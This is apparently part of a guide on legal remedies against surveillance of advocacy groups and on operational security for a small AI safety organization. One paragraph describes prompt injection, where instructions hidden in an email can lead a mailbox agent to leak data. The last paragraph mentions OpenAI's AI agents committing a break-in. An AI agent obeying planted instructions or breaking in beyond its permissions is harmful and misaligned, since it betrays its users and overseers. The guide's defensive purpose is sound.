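American courts protect an advocacy group best when officials openly demand something from it, because the group can refuse, object or sue before giving anything up. Covert monitoring is much harder to stop. The group must first discover the monitoring and then convince a judge that it caused some harm.

### Refusing a demand

A group can refuse many requests. Nobody in the United States has to answer an FBI agent's questions at the door, so the former Extinction Rebellion member who closed his door on two agents broke no law, though lying to them would have been a crime. A group can't turn away officers with a search warrant, but it can often resist a subpoena, because the sender may need a judge to enforce it.

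The leading case on refusing to disclose member lists began in 1956, when Alabama's attorney general, John Patterson, sued to drive the NAACP out of the state, claiming it had not registered properly. He demanded the names and addresses of all its members in Alabama. According to the US Supreme Court, the NAACP handed over nearly everything else he wanted. A state court fined it $100,000 for withholding the list.

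In *NAACP v. Alabama* (1958), the Supreme Court overturned that judgment. The NAACP had shown that members whose names became known had lost jobs and received threats. The Court held that a state needs a strong enough reason to justify scaring people away from a lawful group, and Patterson did not have one.

This protection has limits. In 1961 the Supreme Court voted 5–4 to uphold a law that made Communist organizations give the government their membership lists, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia. A federal board had found that Moscow controlled the American party. An accusation of foreign control could therefore weaken an AI safety group's legal protection as well as its reputation. Even after the NAACP won its case, Alabama's courts kept it from operating in the state until 1964.

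### Asking a court to block or narrow a demand

Donor lists now have similar protection. California used to require charities that raised money there to give the state the names of their largest donors. Two conservative groups refused, and in *Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta* (2021) the Supreme Court struck down the requirement 6–3. The state said it needed the names to catch fraud, but it had hardly ever used them for that. It had also accidentally put nearly 2,000 confidential filings online. A government that wants donor names must now have an important reason and tailor its demand closely to that reason.

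The ruling concerned a requirement that applied to all charities, so officials could still investigate a particular charity and subpoena its donor records, as New Jersey's attorney general, Matthew Platkin, did in 2023. He demanded 28 categories of documents from First Choice Women's Resource Centers, a religious group that counsels pregnant women and opposes abortion. The documents included the names, addresses, phone numbers and employers of most of its donors. Platkin suspected that the group's website misled donors into thinking the group provided abortions, although nobody had complained to his office.

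Lower federal courts dismissed First Choice's lawsuit because no state court had yet ordered the group to hand over its donors' names. On April 29, 2026, the US Supreme Court unanimously reversed them in *First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport*. It held that the demand was already harming the group, since donors may stay away as soon as they hear about it. A promise to keep the names confidential would not remove the harm.

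First Choice won only standing, meaning the right to have a federal court hear its case. That took the group more than two years, and the justices did not decide whether the subpoena was lawful. But its resistance had some effect. The day before a hearing in the appeals court, Platkin offered to accept information on only those donors who had used two particular websites.

An AI safety group that gets a similar demand from a state can now go straight to federal court. It would have a harder time against a federal agency, because First Choice sued under a law that covers state officials. Under older rulings, people generally have to wait to challenge an agency's subpoena until the agency asks a judge to enforce it. But the people in those cases had complained only of future harm, so a group defending its donors might do better.

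Courts almost never block a subpoena from Congress. In 1975 the Supreme Court refused to stop a Senate subcommittee from obtaining an antiwar group's bank records, because the Constitution generally bars judges from interfering with legislators' official work. The senators had sent that subpoena to the bank, so the group could not refuse it. The People's Forum received a subpoena directly from the House, but refusing it would risk prosecution for contempt.

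### Asking for the file

Anyone can ask a federal agency for records under the Freedom of Information Act. The agency can withhold some material, including classified records and anything that would reveal an informant or interfere with an open case. If the subject of a criminal investigation doesn't know about it, the FBI may answer as though the records did not exist. A reply that the FBI found nothing is therefore weak evidence that it has no file.

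Record requests work better for old cases. One produced documents that helped free Eric McDavid, but by then he had spent almost nine years in prison.

The Privacy Act of 1974 seems more promising, because it forbids federal agencies to keep records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights. But it makes an exception for records "pertinent to and within the scope of an authorized law enforcement activity." The government could argue that this covers an FBI assessment, which needs no factual basis. Organizations can't sue under the act, and foreigners without permanent residence, including many AI researchers, generally can't either.

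European law has given peaceful protesters more control over the files kept on them. The best example is the European Court of Human Rights' *Catt v. the United Kingdom* (2019). John Catt, born in 1925, had attended peace demonstrations since 1948. In 2005 he joined protests against an arms factory in Brighton, some of which involved serious disorder. Police arrested him twice for obstructing the highway, but he was never convicted of any offence.

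In March 2010 Catt asked the police what information they held about him. They sent him 66 entries from their "Extremism database," which Mark Kennedy's unit ran. Thirteen entries concerned other events, including a trade union conference. The police refused to delete the entries and gave no reason, so he sued.

Catt won in the Court of Appeal in 2014 but lost in the UK Supreme Court a year later. Lord Sumption, writing for the majority, argued that the police had only recorded what Catt did in public, and that nobody can tell which intelligence will be useful until later. The second argument is true of some intelligence, but it would justify keeping almost anything. Lord Toulson, who dissented, could not see what use the police had for keeping a record of a man's peaceful protests indefinitely.

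The European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously for Catt in January 2019. The court was particularly concerned that the police lacked effective safeguards because, it said, information about political opinions needs extra protection. But as White (2019) points out, the court objected only to the police keeping the information, and accepted that they had been justified in collecting it.

A police inspectorate did more to shrink Catt's file than the courts did. Its 2012 report on undercover operations criticized unnecessary record-keeping and led the police to delete records en masse, apparently leaving only two reports that mentioned him. The government later found four more and couldn't explain why the police had not disclosed them. When Catt asked for his records again in 2015, the police refused, saying that the records helped them manage the risk of future crime and that he might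 be a victim of such crime.

### Suing over secret monitoring

After the Detroit riots of 1967, the US Army began collecting information on civilian protests, mostly from newspapers and other publications. Its agents also attended public meetings. Activists sued, claiming that the program discouraged people from speaking freely. In *Laird v. Tatum* (1972), the US Supreme Court ruled 5–4 that the mere existence of such a program doesn't give anyone the right to sue. The activists had to show that it had harmed them or was about to. Their lawyer had weakened their case by conceding that they weren't "cowed and chilled" themselves and arguing that they represented millions of less courageous Americans.

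Justice William Rehnquist cast the fifth vote. As a Justice Department official, he had told senators that private citizens could not bring this kind of suit. If he had recused himself, a 4–4 tie would have left the activists' earlier victory in place.

The majority called its ruling narrow. It did not approve of the Army's program, and people who could prove an injury could still sue. But people can rarely prove what a secret program did to them. In 2013 the justices ruled 5–4 in *Clapper v. Amnesty International* that lawyers, journalists and human rights groups could not challenge Section 702, the foreign intelligence law, because they couldn't show that the government would collect their messages. The money they had spent to avoid surveillance didn't count as an injury either. If an AI safety group flew staff to Beijing to avoid discussing its work by phone, the cost of the trip probably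 wouldn't count.

First Choice did better than the activists in *Laird* because New Jersey had singled it out and ordered it to produce names. This gives officials an incentive to use informants instead of subpoenas, because a group can go to court over a subpoena for its donor list but may never find out that an informant supplied the same names.

European courts have been more willing to hear people who can't prove that anyone watched them. In 1978 the European Court of Human Rights heard a case from five German lawyers who objected to a phone-tapping law. The judges reasoned that if people had to prove they had been watched, nobody could challenge secret surveillance. But the lawyers lost, because the judges thought the law had adequate safeguards.

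Kate Wilson, by contrast, knew who had deceived her. Kennedy had a sexual relationship with her from late 2003 until she moved to Spain in February 2005. In October 2010 she learned that he was a police officer, and she sued a year later. The higher courts sent her human rights claim to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, a special court for surveillance cases, which ruled in her favor in *Wilson v The Commissioner of Police of the Metropolis & Anor* (2021), almost ten years after she first sued.

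By then the police had admitted that Kennedy subjected her to inhuman and degrading treatment and violated her rights to privacy and free expression. They still disputed other parts of her case, including how much his superiors knew. The judges also found violations of her freedom of association and her right not to suffer discrimination. The police agreed to pay her about £226,000, according to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal's *Order* (2022).

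The judges condemned how the police had used Kennedy against Wilson but did not forbid them to put officers in protest groups. Her case also shows how much a claimant depends on the agency's own records. The logs for the first months of the relationship were missing, and the judges saw no reason to think they had never existed. Wilson had to represent herself for part of the case, and near the end her lawyers worked for free.

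### The Socialist Workers Party's suit

The Socialist Workers Party sued the FBI and other agencies in July 1973. The trial lasted nearly three months in 1981, and Judge Thomas Griesa of the US District Court for the Southern District of New York ruled for the party in August 1986 (*Socialist Workers Party v. Attorney General of US*).

The party proved that between 1960 and 1976 the FBI had used about 300 informants inside the party and its youth wing, and about 1,000 outside them. One of the outside informants worked at a hospital and supplied members' medical records. In the early 1960s about one party member in ten was an FBI informant. Three informants ran for public office as the party's candidates.

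Agents also secretly entered the party's offices at least 204 times. During these entries and a few home break-ins, they took or photographed nearly 10,000 documents. An internal memo from 1966 called the technique "clearly illegal." In about thirty years of this work, there was no sign that any informant had seen a federal crime or helped agents make an arrest for one.

The government fought hardest to protect its informants. In 1978 Griesa held the attorney general in contempt for refusing to show the party's lawyers 14 informant files. An appeals court overturned the order, and a retired judge summarized the files without identifying the informants. This was a sensible compromise, since some informants might have been in danger, but it added to the delay.

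Griesa awarded the party $264,000, made up of $125,000 for the informants, $96,500 for the break-ins and $42,500 for the disruption. The party had sought $40 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *FBI Loses Suit to Socialists*. The FBI had paid its informants in the case about $1.7 million, more than six times the damages. Griesa dismissed the wiretapping claim because the party had not followed the required procedure. He restricted the government's use of illegally obtained records but wouldn't forbid it to collect new ones, because the FBI had closed its investigation in 1976 and he saw no current threat.

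The suit had helped the party long before the ruling. The Militant, the party's newspaper, reports that the party obtained hundreds of thousands of pages of secret files before the trial. In July 1976 an informant in Denver stole party files and showed them to his FBI contact. Because the case was pending, the FBI did not copy or keep them. Two months later Attorney General Levi ended the investigation, though the Church Committee's findings had also put pressure on him.

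Some lawsuits produce rules that limit later surveillance. Activists sued the New York police over political surveillance in 1971, and a 1985 settlement required the police to have specific information about a crime before they investigated political activity. A judge loosened those rules in 2003, after the September 11 attacks, and a later settlement tightened them somewhat. An AI group in New York therefore has some protection that a group in another city may lack, although the rules did not prevent the New York report about "paranoid views regarding AI."

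### Seeking a public inquiry

An inquiry can examine surveillance even if no victim can prove an injury. It can also look at hundreds of cases together and find a pattern that no single lawsuit would reveal. The Church Committee achieved more than any court case about domestic surveillance has. Its work contributed to new FBI guidelines, permanent intelligence committees in both houses of Congress, and the 1978 law on foreign intelligence wiretaps.

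But a group can only ask for an inquiry, and politicians decide whether to hold one. They also control how far it goes. For example, the Home Office could end the British inquiry before it has fully examined how Kennedy's unit deceived women. A small group usually has a better chance of persuading a few legislators to request a review by an inspector general, as members of Congress did over Greenpeace and PETA. That review was useful, but it came out about four years after the last events it covered.

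### How long the remedies took

| Case | Monitoring began | Exposed | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| COINTELPRO | 1956 | 1971 | New FBI rules in 1976; damages for the Socialist Workers Party in 1986 |
| Britain's undercover squads | 1968 | 2010 | Quashed convictions in 2011; Wilson's ruling in 2021 |
| CND phone taps | 1983 | 1985 | A law on future taps in 1985; nothing for CND's leaders |
| Reports on AI's critics | 2025 or earlier | 2026 | None known |

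Burglars, a deceived partner, an MI5 officer and reporters, rather than the courts, uncovered these operations. The table includes only monitoring that has been discovered, so it can't show how long a typical operation stays secret.

The remedies mostly came too late for the people under surveillance. Compensation could not undo the years Wilson spent trusting Kennedy, and the 1976 rules did not help activists who had already lost jobs or marriages. Most AI safety organizations are young and small. If PauseAI had sued in 2023, the year it started, and its case had taken 13 years, as the Socialist Workers Party's did, it would get a ruling in 2036. An AI safety group has a reasonable chance of keeping its donor list from a state official who demands it, but it can't count on a court to stop an informant from copying the list.

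## Operational security for an AI safety organization

A group that can't count on a court to protect its secrets has to protect them itself, but it can't protect everything. The Electronic Frontier Foundation's guide *Your Security Plan* calls trying to do so "impractical and exhausting" and recommends starting with a threat model, a written account of what an organization must protect, from whom, and what that adversary can do. To build one, the group also asks how likely an attempt is, how bad a failure would be, and how much trouble it is willing to take to prevent one.

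Suppose a policy and research group has 15 staff and runs a chat server that anyone can join, with 2,000 volunteers on it. Some of the staff talk in confidence to people who work at AI companies. Everything the group does is legal.

### What the group holds and who might want it

EFF (2015) suggests writing down what data a group keeps, where it keeps it, who can open it and what stops anyone else from doing so. The example group would list its messages with company contacts, unpublished findings on how to get around models' safeguards, donor and payroll records, policy drafts, and everything the volunteers have posted. Stray copies are easy to forget, such as a calendar entry that names a contact or files on an old laptop in a cupboard.

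An AI safety organization's messages with company contacts need the most protection. A leaked policy draft would mostly be embarrassing, but leaked messages may end the career of someone who trusted the organization, and the organization can't reverse that.

| Who | What they would want | How they would probably get it | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police and the FBI | Volunteers' plans, signs of violence, the source of a leak | Reading the server, an informant, a warrant | Files on lawful volunteers; a contact under investigation |
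| Legislators | Donors, foreign ties, conversations with officials | A subpoena | Months of legal work; donors withdraw |
| Litigants, including AI companies | Funding, strategy, messages with employees | A subpoena in a lawsuit | A company identifies and fires a contact |
| Foreign intelligence services | Policy drafts, who advises whom, findings about models | Phishing, spyware, a friendly stranger | Stolen findings; insiders stop trusting the group |
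| Criminals | Money, logins, data to hold for ransom | Fake invoices, phishing, theft | Lost funds and leaked records |

Foreign intelligence services may also be a threat, as there is recent evidence of attempts on people very like the group's staff. In February 2026, hackers posing as a senior Anthropic employee emailed an AI policy analyst at a US think tank, asking for feedback on the military's use of Claude. From July, the same hackers posed as a former White House technology official and invited experts to join an AI policy committee that did not exist. Otto (2026), in *AI policy circles targeted in China-linked phishing operation*, reports that the security firm Proofpoint attributed the emails to a China-aligned group it calls TA419, but did not directly link them to the Chinese government.

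The hackers targeted fewer than ten people. According to *Suspected Chinese hackers posed as US AI insiders, Proofpoint says* (Stan, 2026), Proofpoint, which sells email protection, thought they wanted to learn how the United States makes policy rather than to steal technology. The firm did not say whether any of the attempts worked. Still, the example group hopes to receive unexpected messages from AI company employees about sensitive subjects, so its staff would be unusually easy to fool this way.

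Iranian and North Korean hackers have used similar disguises, posing as journalists and scholars to approach policy experts, according to *Chinese Cyber Actors Impersonate House Committee Chair*, an alert from the law firm Paul Hastings. *Tall Tales* (2026), by Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, describes phishing emails sent to Uyghur, Tibetan, Taiwanese and Hong Kong activists abroad. The emails impersonated people the activists knew or imitated security alerts from technology companies.

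### Ranking the risks

The group can now estimate how likely each risk is in a given year and score the damage from 0 to 100, where 100 means the group exposes all its contacts and has to close. Multiplying the two gives a rough order of priority. The numbers below are guesses for illustration, since nobody has good data on groups like this.

| Risk | Chance in a year | Damage | Chance × damage |
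|---|---|---|---|
| A staff member falls for phishing | 16% | 60 | 9.6 |
| Someone steals or finds an unencrypted laptop | 15% | 40 | 6.0 |
| A subpoena demands internal records | 10% | 40 | 4.0 |
| An informant gets into the private channels | 5% | 50 | 2.5 |
| Criminals trick the group into a payment | 20% | 10 | 2.0 |
| Outsiders read the volunteer server | 100% | 2 | 2.0 |
| Police or border officers search a device | 3% | 50 | 1.5 |
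| A government puts spyware on a phone | 0.5% | 90 | 0.5 |

The 16% combines two guesses, a 30% chance that a convincing phishing campaign reaches the group in a given year and a 5% chance that each of the 15 staff falls for it. The chance of at least one person falling for it is 1 − 0.95¹⁵, or about 54%, and 30% of 54% is about 16%. Because the hackers need only one mistake, telling staff to be careful is a weak defense.

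A group should redo the table when its situation changes. If a congressional committee names the group in a letter, the chance of a subpoena might rise from 10% to 50%, which would move that risk to the top.

Spyware comes last even though it would do the most damage. Some advice in the AI safety community starts with the most damaging threats instead. *Cyber security advice*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes a scale that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky devised for projects building advanced AI. On that scale, security is adequate only if major governments can't steal the project's work without anyone noticing. That standard makes sense for a company guarding a model's weights, but a fifteen-person organization with a policy budget can't meet it and should avoid holding anything that requires it.

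### Logins, devices and travel

A code from a phone often doesn't protect its owner from phishing, and TA419's method shows why. The first email had no link. Once the target replied, the hackers sent a link to a fake Microsoft sign-in window. In this kind of attack, the victim types a password and completes the phone check, and the real Microsoft service accepts both. The hackers then copy the session data that keeps the victim logged in and use it to open the account.

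Passkeys and hardware security keys protect accounts from phishing because they only work with the web address where the user registered them. They won't work on a fake login page, even one that fools the user. Two hardware keys for each of 15 people would cost about $900 at $30 each, and passkeys stored on phones cost nothing. The group also has to turn off older login methods, or hackers can ask users for a code instead. Passkeys don't stop malicious software on a laptop from copying a logged-in session, and they don't protect messages that a court orders the email provider to hand over.

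The US cybersecurity agency CISA recommends phishing-resistant login to civil society groups in a guide it wrote with the FBI, the Department of Homeland Security and foreign partners, according to SoS-VO's *CISA, DHS, FBI and International Partners Publish Guide for Protecting High-Risk Communities*. The advice is sound even for a group that worries about the FBI, because a security key is just as useful against phishing by police. CISA's *Cybersecurity Resources for High-Risk Communities* also lists free tools, including a planner from Consumer Reports that suits a group without a security specialist.

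Staff should also check unexpected approaches through a channel they already trust, such as the switchboard at the person's company or a mutual friend. One target of a fake reporter noticed that most of the messages came during office hours in Taiwan or China, according to ICIJ, a network of investigative journalists. A careful hacker could hide that pattern by scheduling the emails, but a call to the real person would still expose the fraud.

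Encrypting every laptop and phone removes most of the risk from stolen devices, because a thief without the passcode can't read the files. Software updates fix flaws that attackers already know about. Neither helps if an officer seizes a phone while it is unlocked, or if spyware exploits a flaw that the phone's maker hasn't found. The few staff who deal with company contacts could turn on Apple's Lockdown Mode, which disables features that spyware often exploits. It also breaks some websites and attachments, so it probably isn't worth requiring for everyone.

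The simplest precaution for travel is to carry less data. A staff member flying to a conference in London can take a spare laptop with only her slides on it and switch off her phone before passport control, since a phone that is off is harder to break into than one that is on but locked. American border officers can't refuse entry to a citizen for withholding a passcode, but they can keep the phone, and they can turn away a foreign visitor. Staff on visas should therefore get legal advice before they travel. A clean laptop protects old files from a border search or a hotel thief, but it doesn't hide whom the traveler meets.

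Suppose good logins cut the chance of a successful phishing attack from 16% to 1%, and encryption cuts the damage from a lost laptop from 40 to 5. Those risks now score 0.6 and about 0.8, so the subpoena is the highest, at 4.0. Logins and encryption don't reduce the subpoena risk, because the group has to open its own files to answer a lawful demand.

### Keeping less and telling fewer people

The group can, however, decide in advance how much there will be to hand over. If it deletes routine messages after 30 days instead of after five years, a subpoena, theft or hack would expose about a sixtieth as many. The harm falls by less than that, because one message can be enough to identify a company contact. It is safest not to record the most dangerous facts at all. For example, volunteers can join the server under nicknames, and the group doesn't need to know their employers or home addresses.

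Deletion has to follow a written schedule and run automatically, because people forget to do it by hand. A sudden purge after bad news looks like a cover-up even when it isn't, and it doesn't remove copies that other people have kept.

Routine deletion is lawful in the United States, except for records that a group has to keep for tax or other legal reasons or that are under a legal hold. A hold applies once a lawsuit or investigation is under way or reasonably expected, which may be weeks before a subpoena arrives. The group must then switch off automatic deletion for anything relevant, including disappearing messages on personal phones. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation carries up to 20 years in prison. The penalty in a civil case is usually milder but can still decide the outcome. Google let employees' chats be deleted automatically while the games company Epic was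 suing it. In 2023 the judge told jurors they could assume the missing chats would have hurt Google, and Google lost the case.

The group should also keep its public and confidential work on separate systems. A volunteer who becomes a moderator of the volunteer server should gain no access to staff files, and staff should not discuss company contacts on that server, even in its private rooms. An infiltrator who spends a year earning trust there would then see only volunteer conversations. An employee can still paste a confidential message into the wrong window, so separation works best when the two systems look quite different.

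Perhaps three of the 15 staff need to know who the company contacts are. If only those three have the names, hackers who get into one staff account at random have a one in five chance of finding them, rather than a certainty. The limit also reduces what an informant on the staff could report. It doesn't help with a subpoena, which covers whatever any employee holds.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Now is a good time to update your threat model*, argues that groups should rethink such habits because American companies host most of their communications and AI has made it cheap to read every message. The point about cost matters most for the volunteer server. The post also claims that US spy agencies have had on-demand access to all data stored by American companies, which is an overstatement. The documents Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 showed very broad collection, but the companies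 mostly handed over the accounts of particular targets. Moving to a European provider would bring other problems, since a foreign company's servers are a legitimate target for American foreign intelligence.

### Messages from people inside AI companies

Engineers who want to tell the group about a worrying test result usually make the riskiest mistake before the group hears from them, by writing from a work laptop that their employer may be able to read. The group's website should therefore advise people to make contact from a personal phone, off the company's network, through an app such as Signal. Signal users can connect by username, so an engineer doesn't have to reveal a phone number.

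When a company engineer speaks confidentially with an AI safety group, both should set their messages to disappear after a few days, unless a legal hold requires them to keep the messages. The staff member handling the contact should keep the engineer's name out of calendars, contact lists and shared notes. If the group needs a lasting record, it can write down what it learned without naming the source, though the company may still recognize who could have known it.

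These steps make it harder to identify a contact by hacking the group or seizing a phone. They do little against an employer that already suspects someone and checks which employees opened a particular file. Even an encrypted app leaves some metadata.

Before the engineer says anything important, the group should explain that it can promise to fight a demand for names but not to win, and that laws protecting journalists' sources often don't cover a policy group. It should also talk to a lawyer before accepting company documents, because the engineer may be breaking a contract by sharing them and the group could be sued for using them. Often the group doesn't need the documents, since a conversation about which public claims to test may be nearly as useful and much safer for everyone.

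### Chatbots, transcribers and agents as records

AI tools can quickly undo these precautions. A staff member who asks a chatbot to tidy up notes from a confidential call creates a second copy on the servers of an outside company, which may be the company the call was about.

How long the copy lasts depends on which product the staff member used. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) sets out the company's terms. OpenAI published it after a court in the newspaper's copyright lawsuit ordered the company to keep chats it would normally have deleted.

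| OpenAI service | What normally happens to the data | Did the 2025 order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Plus, Pro and Team | OpenAI removes deleted chats within 30 days | Yes |
| ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu | The customer's administrators set how long chats last; OpenAI removes deleted ones within 30 days | No |
| Standard programming interface (API) | OpenAI removes inputs and outputs from its logs after 30 days | Yes |
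| API with zero data retention | OpenAI never stores them | No |

Unless a customer has zero data retention, OpenAI may keep data longer if the law requires it. The order's general requirement to keep new chats ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI said it would keep storing some data from April to September of that year under restricted access. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) notes an exception for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI may therefore have kept a chat that an American user deleted in June 2025, because of a lawsuit that had nothing to do with that user.

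Other providers' terms differ and change over time. Anthropic announced in August 2025 that it would keep consumer chats for five years if users let it train on them and for 30 days if they didn't. The group should check each tool's terms when renewing a subscription, and pay for a plan that lets the group control retention.

An AI company's opponents in court can also obtain its users' chats. In January 2026 a federal court upheld orders for OpenAI to produce 20 million ChatGPT logs without identifying details, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider. Removing an account name gives limited protection to a user who typed "our contact on the evaluation team." Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reported that in March a judge ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million logs and parts of its president's journal, so private journals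 can be disclosed too. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) describes how in December a judge refused to keep a mass shooter's ChatGPT records confidential in lawsuits over the killings. That order shows that courts treat chats much like other records.

The ruling most relevant to a group under investigation concerns Bradley Heppner, a businessman charged with fraud. After learning he was a target, he used Claude to work out possible defenses and later shared the results with his lawyers. FBI agents found about 31 of these documents when they searched his home. In *United States v. Heppner*, Judge Jed Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could read them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that Heppner could not expect confidentiality, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed the company to disclose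 users' data to others, including government regulators. Heppner also lost any protection for what his lawyers had told him by typing it into Claude.

Rakoff left open the possibility that the result might have been different if Heppner's lawyers had told him to use Claude. AI Law Wiki's *United States v Heppner* reports that the court in Warner v. Gilbarco protected material that someone had prepared for a lawsuit with the help of AI, so the law isn't settled. Bloomberg Law's *Heppner Shows Attorney-Client Privilege's Fragility in AI Era* (2026) warns that the reasoning in Heppner could extend to some business versions of chatbots. For now, an employee who has just had a visit from the FBI should consult the group's lawyer, not a chatbot. Zero retention by the chatbot's provider would not have protected Heppner's documents, because they were in his own house.

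Sometimes a group needs to keep its prompts. Minerva26's *The AI Prompts Your Expert Created Just Became Required Disclosures* (2026) reports that a judge recently ordered an expert witness to disclose the prompts her team had used to choose documents for her, because they were part of the basis for her opinion. AI safety researchers who testify in lawsuits against AI companies should save their prompts from the first day.

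Meeting transcription tools are a particular risk. They turn a confidential call into a searchable transcript that names everyone who spoke, rather than a few vague notes, and some tools email it to all the invitees. California also requires everyone's consent before anyone records a confidential call. The group should ban these tools from calls with company contacts and ask at the start whether anybody has one running.

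An AI agent with access to a mailbox is riskier still, because it can read everything its owner can and act on what it reads. An attacker can hide instructions in an ordinary email, and the agent may follow them. In June 2025 Microsoft disclosed that it had fixed a flaw in its Copilot assistant that could have let an attacker steal data by sending someone an email. The group can still use an agent to answer volunteers' questions or sort invoices, but on a separate account that contains nothing else. That limits what an attacker can steal through the agent, though the invoices may still be useful to them.

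### What to do about a suspected informant

With 2,000 volunteers on an open server, the group should assume someone is already reading the posts there for the police, a company or a newspaper. It needs to keep secrets off the server and tell volunteers plainly that their posts are public, but it doesn't need to find out who is reading them.

A person who seems suspicious is a harder case. To study how British climate activists deal with such suspicions, Brough, Jensen and Albrecht attended protests, meetings and a training session and interviewed 15 people in 2023. *On the Virtues of Information Security in the UK Climate Movement* (Brough, Jensen and Albrecht, 2025) reports that some activists looked for people "acting weird," which could mean fidgeting, seeming to contradict themselves or reacting badly to political talk. Others wondered whether members with a strong interest in secure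 technology were undercover police, a suspicion that will drive away people who could help protect the movement.

Such signs also mislead for the same reason that most police flags are wrong, which is that the people being sought are rare. If two of the 2,000 volunteers are informants, and one of them behaves oddly but so do 5% of the other volunteers, the group would suspect about 100 honest people along with one informant. Many of those 100 would be shy, new or foreign. And since the FBI has spread false accusations to break up groups, a rumor about a loyal member might have been planted for that purpose.

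An AI safety group should act on what a person does and ignore guesses about who employs him. If a volunteer urges others to break into a data center, a moderator should remove him that day. He is dangerous to the group whether he is an informant or sincere, and if he is sincere he may be more dangerous to other people. If he has described a real plan to hurt someone, the group should call the police.

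A manager should respond more quietly to someone who keeps asking for secrets. Suppose a new policy analyst asks three colleagues which company the group's source works for, though she doesn't need to know for her job. Her manager can tell her that nobody outside the small circle gets that information, and ask why she wants it. Her reason may be innocent, such as curiosity. If she tries again or copies files she has no reason to open, the manager should write down what she did and when, remove her access, and report it to the director and a lawyer. Nobody should follow her home, search her background for gaps or announce a suspicion to the staff.

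This rule would have been useful against Anna, the informant who pressed Eric McDavid and his friends for a bombing plan. It is less useful against an informant who only listens. Only limiting access protects a group from that kind of informant, though he can do little harm in a channel that contains no secrets.

EFF (2025) advises activists to openly discuss the possibility of an "insider threat" and agree on what information to trust one another with. Doing this before there is a suspect makes it much less personal. Some informants start out frightened and with nobody to tell, so the group should also let staff and volunteers know that if an agent asks them to inform, they can decline to answer, call the group's lawyer and report the approach without fear of blame.

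### What secrecy costs

If the new security rules take each of the 15 staff ten minutes a day, that adds up to about 575 hours over a year of 230 working days, or roughly a third of a full-time job. The group could spend those hours on research, so each rule should protect something that matters.

People also ignore rules that are too much trouble. One group in the study by Brough and colleagues agreed to move from WhatsApp to Signal and later to Slack, but many members didn't switch. Organizers became exhausted from copying messages into every app, and some members stopped reading them. People who had heard the advice to leave their phones at home during protests often brought them anyway because they needed the updates. At one meeting, a respected organizer persuaded people to use Telegram for secure communication, although its group chats have no end-to-end encryption. The example group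 would do better with two systems that everyone uses than with five excellent ones that some members ignore.

Newcomers may find a secretive group unwelcoming. The climate activists worried that unfamiliar apps raised the "bar for entry" and made their groups seem too fringe to join, and some called security-minded members paranoid. The interviews can't show how many people stayed away, and the researchers caution against applying their findings to other movements. Still, a protest group that needs thousands of supporters has more to lose by seeming unwelcoming than a research institute that hires two people a year.

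Secrecy can also make a group look guilty. Some of the activists felt that having Signal on their phones made the police see them as criminals, and one said that not having it had helped after an arrest. Prosecutors in Minnesota counted Signal calls in their indictment. Giving up encryption for this reason would be a mistake, because a leak would harm the group's contacts far more than a prosecutor's insinuation would. But the group can make these habits look ordinary by publishing its deletion schedule and explaining why it protects sources.

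Some people in the AI safety community deliberately choose openness and speed. *Do not be surprised if LessWrong gets hacked* explains that the small team behind the forum operates much like an early-stage startup, makes many choices that favor speed over security, and is not in the business of storing sensitive information securely. This is reasonable for a site where nearly everything is public, and telling users is better than letting them assume their information is secure. It also means that nobody should discuss a source at an AI company in the forum's private messages.

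The example group could run most of its work the same way. Its policy proposals, its volunteer server and most of its research benefit from being public, because strangers can find mistakes and officials can see that there is nothing sinister. A few unpublished findings, some personal records and the names of perhaps a dozen people at AI companies are worth protecting even when that causes real inconvenience.

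## Governance: money, conduct, records and legal demands

Encryption would not have helped in many of the cases that harmed advocacy groups most. India cancelled thousands of nonprofits' foreign funding licences over missing annual returns. PauseAI had to answer for messages a near-stranger posted in public, and Stop AI for the alleged actions of one of its founders. In cases like these, a group needs to be able to account for its money, enforce its own rules and find its records.

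American nonprofits have had more reason to prepare since Trump signed NSPM-7. The law firm Arnold & Porter's guide *What to Do if the Government Comes Knocking* (2026) describes how federal agents searched the offices of the Ohio Organizing Collaborative, a voter registration group, in June 2026. The agents also went to employees' homes to ask for information and devices, and served some employees with subpoenas. None of the groups named in the guide works on AI, and law firms get more business when clients are worried, but most of the guide's advice costs little to follow.

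### Foreign grants and donor names

Suppose the 15-person policy and research group spends $2.4 million a year, some of it from foundations abroad. FARA coverage depends on whether a foreign principal orders or requests the work, not on the money alone. Once a year, someone who did not raise the money should therefore read each foreign grant agreement and related emails for requests to support a bill or meet an official. That person should also trace any regranted money to its original source and, as Covington (2025) advises, check the donors against sanctions lists.

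The group can test its filing by checking how quickly it could answer a real demand. According to ICNL, the House Select Committee on China asked the Heartland China Association, an American nonprofit, for its agreements with Chinese partners, its communications with certain US officials and records of all its foreign funding. If the group would need three weeks to assemble equivalent records, it should fix its filing now.

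A short log of meetings with foreign officials and funders would help too. A committee could subpoena it, but without it, staff might have to reconstruct two years of meetings from memory. The log should leave out confidential contacts at AI companies.

Groups that give grants need written agreements on how recipients may use the money, and reports on how they spent it. Morgan Lewis (2025), another law firm, expects pressure on nonprofits to show that their grants have no link to violence, even an indirect one. Nobody can prove the absence of any link, but an agreement and a spending report are reasonable evidence of care. The Georgia Center for Nonprofits suggests sending funders a written statement against violence and lawbreaking for their files, and keeping money for protest-related work separate from other funds.

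Deciding what to publish about donors is harder. The best argument for full disclosure is that people speculate about secret donors, and a donor looks worse when a reporter uncovers them than when the group names them itself. Disclosure matters most for evaluators. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* describes how Redwood Research, which helped investigate a break-in by OpenAI's own AI agents in July 2026, depends on the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Much of the next round of philanthropic funding may come from people who own shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. Readers of an evaluator's reports should know if its donors get richer when a company does well.

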